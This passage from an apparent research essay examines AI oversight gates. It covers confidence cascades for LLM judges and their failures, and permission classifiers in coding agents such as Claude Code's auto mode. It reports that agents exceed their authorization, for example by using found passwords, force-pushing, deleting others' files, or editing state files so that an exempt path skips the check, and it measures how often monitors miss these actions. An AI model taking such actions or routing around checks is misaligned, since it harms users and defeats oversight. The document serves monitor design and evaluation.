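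| Length of the solution | 0.49–0.57 | 0.54 | 0.21 |
| Average uncertainty about the next token | 0.24–0.26 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

A model's inconsistency and the length of its reasoning both help indicate how hard a problem is, even among problems that the model solved. Caldarella and colleagues found that length greatly overstates how much reasoning a problem needs, but it can still be used to rank problems roughly by difficulty. The model's uncertainty about the next token is a weak signal of difficulty, perhaps because most tokens concern wording and layout.

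The last column is discouraging for oversight because the signals almost disappear on problems the model got wrong. Part of the drop may be statistical, since failed problems are mostly hard, so they differ less in difficulty. Even so, a model that fails a very hard problem may show little more sign of trouble than one that fails an easy problem.

These correlations also depend on whose difficulty is measured. The failure rate across eight models had a rank correlation with human difficulty of only 0.35 on HARP and 0.54 on AMC. When Bao and colleagues split the eight models into two groups of four, the groups' difficulty rankings correlated at 0.85 on AMC but only 0.52 on HARP. A judge that relies on difficulty ratings from other models or from people will therefore often put its effort into the wrong problems.

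Even an accurate difficulty ranking wouldn't identify the best items to escalate. Bao and colleagues replaced two small models' answers to AMC problems with GPT-5.4's. Accuracy rose by 33 percentage points on the hardest group of problems, 46 on the next hardest and 31 on the third hardest. It fell by 6 points on the easiest problems, because the small models had got all of those right. The hardest group gained less than the next hardest because GPT-5.4 also got two thirds of its problems wrong.

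Bao and colleagues therefore tried escalating only problems with a moderate level of inconsistency, this time to GPT-5.5. Across four tests of 280 questions each, this beat the best alternative by 0.3 to 4.4 percentage points, a margin of two questions or fewer in three of the tests. The best alternative was usually selecting problems at random, which beat selecting them by length, next-token uncertainty or a single cut-off on inconsistency.

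### The hard-easy effect

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. One explanation is purely statistical. Suppose a student gets 70% of questions right but can't tell which ones are hard, so is 70% confident in every answer. That confidence is correct on average, but it is 40 points too high on questions the student has a 30% chance of getting right and 20 points too low on those with a 90% chance. A student with a partial sense of difficulty would show a milder version of the same pattern.

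*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found the effect in eleven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 but none of today's strongest. Across all tests, the models' confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy 79%. They were overconfident on logic questions from a law school entrance exam. On easier science and reading questions, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

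Those tests differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues designed one in which only the difficulty changes. The model is told a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at which the person died, and gives the probability that the guess is within a certain number of years. US life tables give the true probability. When the guess had to be within one year, the model's average confidence was 34% and the true probability was 10%. When it had to be within 20 years, confidence was 81% and the true probability was 92%. From the hardest version to the easiest, the true probability rose by 82 percentage points, but confidence rose by only 46.

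Reasoning models adjusted their confidence to difficulty much better than ordinary chat models did. For every 10 points of added difficulty, overconfidence grew by about 1.7 points in the reasoning models and 7.3 in the chat models. Claude Haiku 3's overconfidence grew by almost exactly 10 points, so the model's confidence hardly changed with difficulty.

The effect mainly harms gates with a fixed confidence threshold, which let too many hard items through without a deep check and send too many easy ones to get one. A gate that ranks items by confidence is unaffected as long as confidence still falls when the chance of success falls. Neither kind of gate would work with Haiku's nearly constant confidence.

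### Does effort follow difficulty?

A model can also adjust its effort to difficulty without reporting an estimate. Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When2Think*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to decide whether to reason before answering and for how long. During training, a correct answer earns a bonus, which is largest when the model skips reasoning. If the model does reason, it keeps this fraction of the bonus:

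exp(−αT/τ)

Here T is the number of tokens in the response, τ is the average number that a reference model used on the same problem, and α is 0.9 times the reference model's success rate. Long reasoning loses more reward on easy problems. A response of average length keeps about 41% of the bonus on a problem that the reference model always solves, but 91% on one that it solves 10% of the time.

Shim and colleagues tested the result on MATH-500, a set of problems with human difficulty levels from 1 to 5.

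| Level | Original model: accuracy | Original model: tokens | When2Think: accuracy | When2Think: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.1% | 1,199 | 95.8% | 619 |
| 2 | 91.8% | 1,724 | 92.9% | 862 |
| 3 | 85.7% | 2,530 | 90.5% | 1,447 |
| 4 | 79.4% | 4,006 | 84.5% | 2,277 |
| 5 | 71.0% | 6,830 | 70.7% | 4,554 |

The trained model reasoned on about 20% of its attempts at level 1 and over 70% at level 5. The original model already put more effort into harder problems, using almost six times as many tokens at level 5 as at level 1. Training increased that ratio to more than seven by cutting about half the tokens on the easiest problems and a third on the hardest.

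Other training methods show how such a model can misjudge the effort a problem needs. AdaptThink, an earlier method that used the same training problems, cut tokens at level 5 to 2,525, but accuracy fell to 65%. DeepScaleR-Preview, a standard reasoning model trained on those problems, got 76% at level 5 with only slightly more tokens than When2Think. So When2Think saved tokens on easy problems but was not the most accurate model on hard ones.

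When2Think was trained only on mathematics, and its choice of when to reason did not transfer well to other subjects. Across twelve other subjects, it reasoned on 97% of easy questions and 99% of hard ones. On average it still reasoned longer on harder questions, but not in every subject. In law it used about 1,800 tokens on both easy and hard questions, though its accuracy fell from 33% on the easy ones to 23% on the hard ones. In economics it used fewer tokens on hard questions than on easy ones.

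### From solving to checking

A judge's misses depend heavily on the answer, so a probe for a judge would have to use the answer as well as the problem. To fit the probe, developers would need examples of the judge's wrong verdicts. They can find these with an answer key when the problem has a final answer. For proofs or essays, someone has to find the flaws that the judge missed, and the subtle ones, which matter most, are the hardest to find.

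Variation among verdicts is also less informative than variation among answers. Random choices among five options match in a fifth of pairs, so frequent agreement is good evidence that the model isn't guessing. Random verdicts of "correct" or "incorrect" match in half of pairs, so agreement between them is weaker evidence. A judge may also make the same mistake every time. The one that overlooked the two 2s in the primes problem might overlook them however often it rereads the solution. Bao and colleagues' signals were much weaker on problems that the model got wrong. If the same is true of verdicts, variation among them will give little warning that a judge has missed an error.

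One of Michael and colleagues' tests resembled checking. Each model saw a question with a ready-made answer and stated the probability that the answer was right. About half the answers were deliberately false. On average, these probabilities were higher than the share of right answers, so the models leaned towards accepting false answers. Michael and colleagues left out their usual instruction to reason step by step, so the test was closer to a quick check than a deep one.

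## Whether a judge's confidence marks the verdicts it gets wrong

A gate can also run after the quick check and use the judge's confidence in its verdict. By then the judge has read the answer as well as the problem, so its confidence, unlike problem difficulty, may reflect flaws in that particular answer.

### How a confidence gate works

The judge gives a verdict, such as "answer A is better", with a confidence score between 0 and 1. The gate lets the verdict stand if the score is at least a set threshold, say 0.9. Otherwise, it sends the item to a stronger judge or a person, whose verdict replaces the first one. Several judges connected this way, cheapest first, form a cascade.

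*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of getting a judge's confidence score. The first is to ask the judge how confident it is. The second is to run it ten times and count how often it gives its most common verdict. The third is to use the probabilities the model assigns to "A" and "B" when it produces its final word. With the third method, if a model gives "A" a probability of 0.6 and "B" 0.2, its confidence in A is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75.

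Most of the 14 models tested on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs in which one answer is correct and the other is subtly wrong, were overconfident. GPT-4o picked the correct answer in half of the pairs, and its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 39 percentage points on average. Estimating confidence from repeated runs or token probabilities gave larger gaps, of 47 and 45 points. The two most accurate models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, were right about 77% of the time and had gaps of about 12 points. GPT-4o's confidence was mostly between 90% and 100%, so a threshold of 90% would have accepted most of its verdicts, whether right or wrong.

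### A threshold with a guarantee

One way to deal with overconfidence is to measure how often verdicts with a confidence score of, say, 0.9 are right, instead of assuming that 90% are. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) uses this idea to build a cascade with a statistical guarantee. The user picks a target, such as 90% agreement with people, and supplies a few hundred items that people have already judged.

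The procedure starts with a very strict threshold, such as 0.999, and gradually lowers it. At each step it counts the verdicts that reach the threshold and how many of them disagree with the human majority. From these counts it calculates an upper limit on the true rate of disagreement, allowing for the small sample. The search ends when this limit exceeds the permitted 10%, and the gate uses the last threshold that passed.

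Suppose 200 verdicts have a confidence of at least 0.95 and 12 of them disagree with people. The observed disagreement rate is 6% and its upper limit, at 90% certainty, is about 9%, so the threshold passes. At 0.9, 300 verdicts qualify and 27 disagree. The observed rate of 9% would be acceptable on its own, but the upper limit of about 11.5% is too high, so the threshold stays at 0.95.

The guarantee is

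P(judge agrees with the human majority | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

Here λ is the threshold and α is the rate of disagreement the user tolerates. The labelled sample may be unrepresentative by chance, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen probability, 90% in this example.

Jung and colleagues tested the procedure on real conversations with chatbots. They set a target of 85% agreement and did 1,000 runs, each with a random choice of labelled items. When they set GPT-4's threshold from the observed rate alone, it met the target in only 54% of runs. Their cascade, which went from Mistral-7B to GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, met it in 91%. GPT-4 supplied less than a fifth of the cascade's verdicts, but the cascade gave a verdict on only 63% of the items. On the rest, even GPT-4's confidence was too low, so an overseer would have to send them to people or reject them.

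Coverage depends on how well the confidence score ranks verdicts. When GPT-4 stated its confidence, AUROC was 0.55, barely better than guessing. Jung and colleagues instead showed the judge a few examples of one person's choices before it judged the item, repeated this for five people, and averaged the probabilities. Confidence falls when the five simulated people disagree. This method raised AUROC to 0.72 on chat answers and 0.76 on summaries, but using five prompts per item made the cascade 2.8 times as expensive as asking GPT-4 once. A version with one prompt cost a third less than GPT-4 and covered almost as many items.

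The guarantee is limited for an overseer because it only covers agreement with people. If most people overlook a flaw and the judge does too, the verdict counts as a success. The guarantee is also an average over all accepted verdicts, so it can hold even if the judge is usually wrong on a rare kind of item.

Setting a confidence threshold on labelled items assumes, above all, that new items resemble them. Jung and colleagues tested this by setting thresholds on answers from some chatbots and applying them to answers from others. The cascade still met its targets more than 90% of the time. This is good evidence that a threshold can still work when a new model is introduced. It is weaker evidence that one would work on a policy in training, because none of those chatbots was learning from the judge's verdicts.

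The search also works well only if disagreement falls as confidence rises. If errors cluster among the most confident verdicts, the search can end almost at once, leaving the gate very few verdicts to accept. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) found in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* that, on 500 further chat examples, GPT-4's agreement with people did not always rise with its confidence, even with simulated people.

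They therefore trained a small neural network to produce the score from the judge's probabilities. The training data are pairs of verdicts, one that people agreed with and one that they did not. The network makes an error on a pair unless

C(agreed) ≥ C(disagreed) + γ

where C is the confidence and γ is a margin. With a margin of zero, the share of errors is one minus the AUROC, leaving ties aside, so the network trains directly on ranking. A wider margin makes the ranking more likely to hold on new items but is harder to achieve, so training adjusts the margin as well.

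Jin and colleagues report that this method improved the ranking and met agreement targets more often. It takes a lot of computation, because the judge has to run once for every subset of each person's examples. Five examples from each of five people would mean 155 runs per item. The theory still assumes that new items come from the same source as the training items.

### A cheap judge in front of GPT-6

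Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, tested a confidence gate with much newer models. JEV, made by the company TypeSafe, returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. Li and colleagues used the largest probability as JEV's confidence. When it was low, the gate passed the judgment to GPT-6 Astra with a low reasoning setting. When the task was to choose between two answers, JEV judged them in both orders and the gate used the average. A thousand judgments cost about 4 cents with JEV and $12 with GPT-6.

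| Test | Task | JEV correct | GPT-6 correct | AUROC of JEV's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Choose the better of two answers | 92.5% | 92.5% | 0.88 |
| HaluEval | Check an answer against supplied evidence | 87.3% | 88.4% | 0.83 |
| JudgeBench | Find the correct answer to a hard question | 78.6% | 93.1% | 0.73 |

JEV kept up with GPT-6 when the verdict was clear from the text. It fell behind when the judge had to work something out, by about 13 points on code, 14 on mathematics and 28 on logic puzzles. JEV made the most errors on JudgeBench, where its confidence was also a weaker guide to which verdicts were wrong.

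Even so, JEV's confidence separated the items where a deep check by GPT-6 helped from those where it didn't. JEV had a confidence of at least 0.9 on 3,744 of the 4,850 items in these tests, and on those it was about as accurate as GPT-6 (94.7% and 94.4%). On the other 1,106 items, JEV was right 68% of the time and GPT-6 75%.

For the main test, Li and colleagues chose the threshold on 96 pairs of answers and applied it unchanged to 1,610 others. The gate escalated 31.5% of these 1,610 pairs, and the escalated pairs contained 85% of JEV's errors. A random selection of the same size would have contained about 31.5%. The cascade was right on 93.4% of the pairs, compared with 90.9% for JEV alone and 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, and it cost 41% as much as GPT-6. The cascade beat GPT-6 because JEV was right about some pairs that GPT-6 got wrong, and the gate kept many of those verdicts.

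Five sixths of the pairs came from RewardBench, which makes the cascade look better than it would on a more even mix. On those pairs, it was 1.3 points more accurate than GPT-6 at 27% of the cost. On the JudgeBench pairs, it escalated 65%, cost only a third less than GPT-6 and was 0.7 points less accurate, which could be chance.

Li and colleagues also compared the gate with random escalation on all 4,850 items, at equal cost. The gate scored 90.2% and random escalation 89.0%, compared with 88.3% for JEV alone and 90.0% for GPT-6 alone. The gate therefore matched GPT-6 at a third of its cost. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the test on 1,610 pairs.

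Informative confidence matters more than accuracy in a first judge. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was more accurate than JEV on JudgeBench, at 87%, but 68% of its errors had a confidence of 0.9 or higher, compared with 12% of JEV's. As a result, about 9% of all Gemini's verdicts on JudgeBench were both confident and wrong, compared with fewer than 3% of JEV's. GPT-6 did well on both accuracy and confidence. Its AUROC on JudgeBench was 0.91, and only 2% of its confident verdicts were wrong, so not all language models have the severe overconfidence that Tian and colleagues found in GPT-4o.

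### Where the gate failed

The same 96 pairs gave a bad threshold when the stronger judge was GPT-5.6 Sol. Li and colleagues chose 0.7, the threshold that escalated the fewest labelled pairs while losing no more than two points of accuracy on them. On new RewardBench pairs, the cascade was slightly more accurate than GPT-5.6 Sol alone. On new JudgeBench pairs, it escalated only 28.5% and lost 4.8 points of accuracy. Only 32 of the 96 labelled pairs came from JudgeBench, too few to reveal the problem.

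When Li and colleagues repeated the choice with many random samples, the rule lost more than two points in 40% to 50% of them, so the earlier result was not just bad luck. Extra labels did not help. They then applied the two-point limit to a pessimistic estimate of the loss, much as Jung and colleagues do with disagreement. With about 100 labels, this reduced the failure rate to 5%, and a separate threshold for each benchmark reduced it to under 1%.

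Li and colleagues tried the stricter rule live on 570 pairs from two new sets of hard questions. JEV was right on 76% of them and GPT-6 on 90%. The cascade exactly matched GPT-6's accuracy, but it had to escalate 74% of the pairs, so it saved only a quarter. The median response time hardly changed. On questions about following precise formatting instructions, the AUROC of JEV's confidence was only 0.57. Such a gate can keep its accuracy on unfamiliar work if someone first labels about 100 examples, but it may save little.

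The worst results came from 200 chatbot responses that the judges had to check for false claims without any reference text. JEV agreed with the human labels on 53.5% of them, GPT-4.1 mini on 54% and GPT-5.4 on 56%, all close to chance. Yet their average confidence was between 0.91 and 0.96, and JEV's AUROC was 0.50. No confidence threshold would have helped, because the confident verdicts were no more accurate than the others and the stronger judge could not correct them. Wrong labels may explain part of this result, since Li and colleagues found many elsewhere in the same benchmark. But overseers often have to check long prose without a reference, so the failure matters more than the small sample suggests. JEV's confidence also became less informative when the wrong answer was written more elaborately than the right one.

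### Errors that both judges make

Escalation corrects an error only if the second judge gets the item right. On JudgeBench, JEV made 75 errors and GPT-6 corrected 60 of them. Both judges got the other 15 wrong, so even a perfect gate could not have raised accuracy above 95.7%. Those 15 items had a high error risk but no benefit from a deep check.

Judges are most likely to share the errors they make with high confidence. JEV's confidence was 100% on 2,332 of the items in Li and colleagues' main tests. JEV was wrong on about 50 of these items, and the two judges were both right or both wrong on all but two of the 2,332. Some of these errors are probably mistakes in the benchmark's labels. When a person rechecked 26 HaluEval items on which both judges had been marked wrong, the evidence did not support the label on 24.

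Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, measured this overlap using JEV and three inexpensive language models, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The judges rated essays, dialogues and other texts on graded scales. On the items with JEV's 84 most confident errors, 242 of the three models' 252 verdicts (96%) gave the same wrong rating as JEV.

Judges that all tend to rate harshly will often agree by coincidence, so the researchers calculated how often each model gave the same wrong rating on other items with the same criterion and correct rating. Those rates predicted an overlap of only 50%. More expensive models from the same companies repeated 95% of the errors. Perplexity's Decider, another model that returns only probabilities, overlapped somewhat less with the language models, at 86.5%.

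As a result, cascades that started with JEV saved money but added little accuracy. With the inexpensive models as the second judge, they beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even when Rao and Callison-Burch chose the thresholds using the correct ratings.

Some of these verdicts may not have been errors. An error here means a disagreement with the average human rating, and the raters disagreed with each other on 62 of the 72 confident errors that several people had rated. The models may simply interpret vague criteria in the same way. The 96% figure is therefore better evidence about ratings of quality than about hidden bugs or false claims.

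Shared errors also make a gate look better than it is. If developers recheck a sample of accepted verdicts with another language model, that model will tend to confirm the errors it shares with the first judge. Developers would need people, or tests with known answers, to find those errors.

### Moving a gate to a new task

Developers can correct overconfidence by rescaling the scores. The simplest method, temperature scaling, converts the confidence to log-odds and divides it by a number T. If T is 2, a confidence of 99% becomes 91%, and 90% becomes 75%. Platt scaling also scales the log-odds, then adds a constant. Neither method normally changes how verdicts rank by confidence, so AUROC stays the same. Rescaling can therefore fix a threshold that accepts too many verdicts, but it cannot help a judge whose confident verdicts are no more accurate than its doubtful ones.

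A correction fitted to one task may also be wrong for another. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested this on eight tasks, including mathematics, code and summaries. Their main test used eight small judges. They fitted corrections on one task and applied them to another, in 448 combinations. They counted a correction as harmful if it increased the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

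| Correction | Labels used | Share of cases made worse |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | From the old task | 34% |
| Temperature scaling | From the old task | 13% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 from the new task | 9% |

The individual results are noisy because each task had only 40 items, but labels from the new task kept their advantage when Afrin and Shihab repeated the test on answers from a different model. They also ran a smaller test with a much stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Platt scaling fitted on other tasks made the judge's confidence less accurate on average, but fitting it on 16 labels from the new task never did.

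A large difference in the share of correct answers between the old task and the new one may not reliably predict when a correction will fail. Afrin and Shihab found a correlation of only 0.25 between this difference and the harm from Platt scaling, with a margin of error that included zero. With answers from the second model, the correlation fell to 0.09.

Li and colleagues saw similar results with JEV. Temperature scaling fitted on a small sample improved its probabilities on HaluEval but worsened them on RewardBench and JudgeBench. The threshold needed to stay within half a point of GPT-6's accuracy also varied. The gate could accept everything on RewardBench but needed a threshold of 0.8 on HaluEval and 0.99 on JudgeBench.

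Better calibration can lead to worse decisions if the threshold stays the same. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, the gate accepted answers with a score of at least 0.5. After Platt scaling, many scores fell below 0.5, and the share of accepted answers dropped from 74% to 37%. The average penalty, counting both errors and abstentions, rose by more than 40%.

### Sending doubtful verdicts to people

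People are an obvious choice for the second judge, since they may make different mistakes from a language model. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested this by checking the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from responses by Gemini, Google's chatbot. An AI rater searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of runs that gave the most common verdict.

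The AI rater was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for a majority vote of about five people. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Sending those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The gain is smaller than the 11-point difference on those sentences because they were only 15% of the total.

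Jain and colleagues then showed people the AI's search results and selected quotations, but not its verdict, which raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they accepted its wrong verdicts more often. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers picked the threshold from those that worked best on the same sentences. The benefit of the quotations disappeared in a later round with more experienced raters, although sending doubtful sentences to people still improved accuracy.

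A larger follow-up, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), had less encouraging results. Its 3,957 items came from eight datasets and included dangerous plans by AI agents, deceptive answers and biased statements. Groups of three people were right on 62.5% of the items, and a Claude Sonnet model was right on 65.3%. The people were right and the model wrong on 12.7%, so a perfect gate, sending only those items to people, would have reached 78.0%.

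Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence scores, corrections and pairings of people with models. Even with the best routing rule for each combination, chosen after the fact, routing averaged 0.3 points worse than using the better of the two sources alone. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini, and rescaling improved calibration but did not reliably improve the ranking. These findings probably differ from the DeepMind result partly because Jain and colleagues tuned their gate to a single task, while Shi and colleagues fitted each rule to several datasets at once.

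People shared fewer errors with the models than the models shared with each other. The correlation between errors was 0.41 for people and models, and 0.60 for Sonnet and Gemini. Much of this advantage disappeared when people worked with AI suggestions. On the items that Sonnet got wrong, groups working alone were right 36.7% of the time. Groups that saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short explanation, were right 20.6% of the time.

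## Two-stage checkers in use, and the human approval they replaced

Coding agents now depend on gates for routine decisions. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier checks the agent's actions in place of the user. This mode is now the default on every plan for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

### Which actions get a check at all

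Anthropic explained in March 2026 that auto mode first sorts actions by type. Reading and searching files can't change anything, so they run without a check. Commands that match a rule the user wrote in advance also skip the check, unless the rule is so broad that it would let the agent run any code. Edits inside the project folder are exempt too, because version control keeps earlier versions and the user can review the changes later. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder go to the classifier.

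The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its commands. In the first stage, it produces one token, yes to block or no to allow, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If the token is no, the action runs. If it is yes, the same model gets the same material again, but the final instruction now asks it to reason carefully before deciding.

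The exemptions can also let through actions that go too far, because the classifier never checks exempt actions. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 system administration tasks that left unclear how far the agent was allowed to go. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 93 were exempt file edits. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went too far, and the classifier missed 70% even of those it checked. The exemption did the most damage in tasks about cleaning up old files. When the expected command was unavailable, agents edited the files that record the system's state, which had the same effect without a check. Because the tasks were deliberately ambiguous, ordinary work should produce far fewer misses.

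Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, exempts actions from review if they stay inside a sandbox, a closed environment that limits which files and networks a command can reach. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no approval. A second model reasoned briefly about each of the other 720 and denied seven. The agent then found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and asked the user in three. On synthetic examples of agents exceeding their instructions, the reviewer denied 90.3%. The sandbox's limits make the exemption safer, but Trębacz and colleagues point out that an agent can still misbehave inside it unseen.

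### Why more thought led to more misses

Anthropic measured the first stage alone and then both stages together. The main test of misses used 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent tried to help but did more than the user had authorised, for example by using a password it happened to find.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
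| Misses on 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Reasoning removed about 95% of the false alarms, but misses more than doubled. The reason is that only flagged actions get more thought. The second stage can release an action that the first stage flagged, but it never receives an action that the first stage allowed. Misses can therefore only stay the same or rise:

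total misses = first-stage misses + (dangerous actions flagged × share the second stage releases)

The first stage flags 93.4% of the overeager actions, and both stages together block 83%. The second stage therefore blocks about 89% (0.83/0.934) of the overeager actions it receives and wrongly releases the other 11%. For the synthetic data leaks, the same calculation shows that it wrongly releases 4%.

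The benefit of the deep check, q − d, therefore depends on whether the action flagged by the first stage is safe or dangerous. If it is safe, the quick verdict is wrong and the deep one is wrong about 5% of the time, so the benefit is about 95 percentage points. If it is dangerous, the quick verdict is right and the deep one is wrong 11% of the time, so the benefit is minus 11 points. The second stage reduces total errors only because safe actions far outnumber dangerous ones.

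Suppose 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous. The second stage then removes about 810 false alarms and lets through one more dangerous action. A false alarm in auto mode usually leads to just one retry, because the agent learns that its action was blocked and looks for another way. Accepting 810 more retries might therefore be worthwhile if it prevented the deletion of one database. But with the first stage alone, the false alarm rate is 8.5%, and a session would reach auto mode's limit of twenty blocks after about 235 actions, compared with 5,000 at the two-stage rate of 0.4%.

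A gate can also escalate both doubtful approvals and doubtful blocks, as the cascade from JEV to GPT-6 did. In auto mode, the second stage would then review doubtful approvals and might catch some of the 6.6% that the first stage misses. It would no longer review confident blocks, so it could not release the dangerous actions among them.

Both changes have drawbacks. The first stage allows about 9,150 of every 10,000 ordinary actions, so escalating only the most doubtful tenth of these would add about 915 deep checks to the present 850. Any safe actions that the first stage confidently blocked would stay blocked. The gain might also be modest, because a first stage that blocks when in doubt already flags many doubtful actions. It would depend on how well the first stage's confidence separates its errors from its correct decisions, and Anthropic's article gives no AUROC for that.

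The size of the increase in misses is uncertain. With 52 actions, 17% is nine misses, and the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The estimate that the second stage releases 11% depends on only five or six actions. The direction of the change is much more certain, because it follows from the design.

### Danger recognised, consent misjudged

Anthropic examined the misses and found that in most of them, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, and the agent might then force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the project. The request is related to the force-push but doesn't authorise it. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated this as permission for the new one. Anthropic tried changing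 the instructions to fix the problem, but every change did more harm than good.

This diagnosis fits a second stage that releases dangerous actions. A model asked to think carefully about whether the user agreed will look for evidence of agreement, and a long conversation usually contains something that looks like agreement. Often the user never said how far the agent could go, so the evidence doesn't settle the question and more reasoning is unlikely to help.

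In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026), Yang, Zhou and colleagues tested how much of the problem comes from missing information. They ran the checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, a similar agent from China, on the same administration tasks that Ji and colleagues used. An answer key specified which files, jobs or services the agent could change. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the user didn't mention this limit. The agent proposed deleting someone else's files, and the checker approved.

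The three checkers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions the key forbade. They blocked permitted actions about as often as forbidden ones, so there was no statistically significant evidence that they could tell the two apart. For 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, the rule forbidding them appeared in neither the user's request nor the output of earlier commands.

Yang and colleagues then had the checkers judge the same recorded actions again, with and without a sentence stating which objects the agent could change.

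| Checker | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Adding one sentence reduced both misses and false alarms, which neither of auto mode's stages can do alone. Stronger models did not have the same effect. Codex's checker missed 77 of 84 forbidden actions with its usual model and 82 with a stronger one, and the result for Qwen Code hardly changed. With Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the model refused every second-stage request and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, false alarms rose from 23 to 134.

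As with the village church, a checker can't get missing information by thinking longer. It can't deduce an unstated rule, though it could ask the user. Even if it knows the rule, it may lack a fact about the action. A command to cancel a computing job often contains only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in the output of an earlier command. Ten model settings using a common checking procedure missed 60% of forbidden cancellations after the limits were stated. Adding the earlier output reduced this to 4%.

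A checker may also judge consent correctly and still approve a forbidden action. In one run with stated limits, Codex's checker rated 30 forbidden actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky. It approved 16 of them, usually because the effects seemed small or reversible.

Yang and colleagues wrote the added sentences from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, while real users' instructions often are not. The results therefore show how well the checkers apply clear rules. Auto mode lets users state such rules. According to Anthropic's documentation, if a user says "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes until the user lifts the ban. But the ban exists only in the conversation, so it can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space. Before running a command that might erase unsaved work, Claude Code also checks whether there is any and gives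 the classifier the result, which the classifier could not learn by reasoning.

### What people do with approval prompts

Auto mode replaced a check that people were supposed to perform on every risky action. In practice, they approved almost everything. Anthropic reported in March that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and the share was 97% in its August figures. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so a high approval rate is partly justified. Anthropic attributes the rest to approval fatigue, in which people who answer many prompts stop paying attention to them.

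The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. This suggests that people save their scrutiny for the plan, which determines the next hour of work, and give very little to the fortieth command they are asked to approve. The comparison is not conclusive, because a user may reject a safe plan to get a different design, whereas a routine command offers little to object to.

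Plans are also easier to read. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of agents damaging files, and problems with human review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt had given the user too little information. In the paper's example, a prompt to run a Python setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any instructions. A person who spends ten more seconds on the prompt learns nothing more unless they open the script.

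Many users turn off some or all approval prompts. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. These settings are also gates, but the user chooses them once, before seeing the actions they will apply to.

Even careful reviewers check some things less closely than others. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference could be due to chance.

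Developers rationed their scrutiny partly by risk. 21% often approved requests to read passwords or other sensitive files without close review, compared with 36% for requests to use the internet or connected services. But developers who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who knew of none (70% compared with 43%). The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers working on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported less scrutiny than others for six of the seven types of action. All of these findings are self-reported, and the survey can't show which approvals were mistakes.

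### A thousand testers and one planted command

To measure mistakes directly, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, recruited through a research vendor, to do a coding task with Claude Code. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The command did not run even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured.

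People rejected the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that people approved and allowed 6 that people rejected.

| | Tester rejected | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
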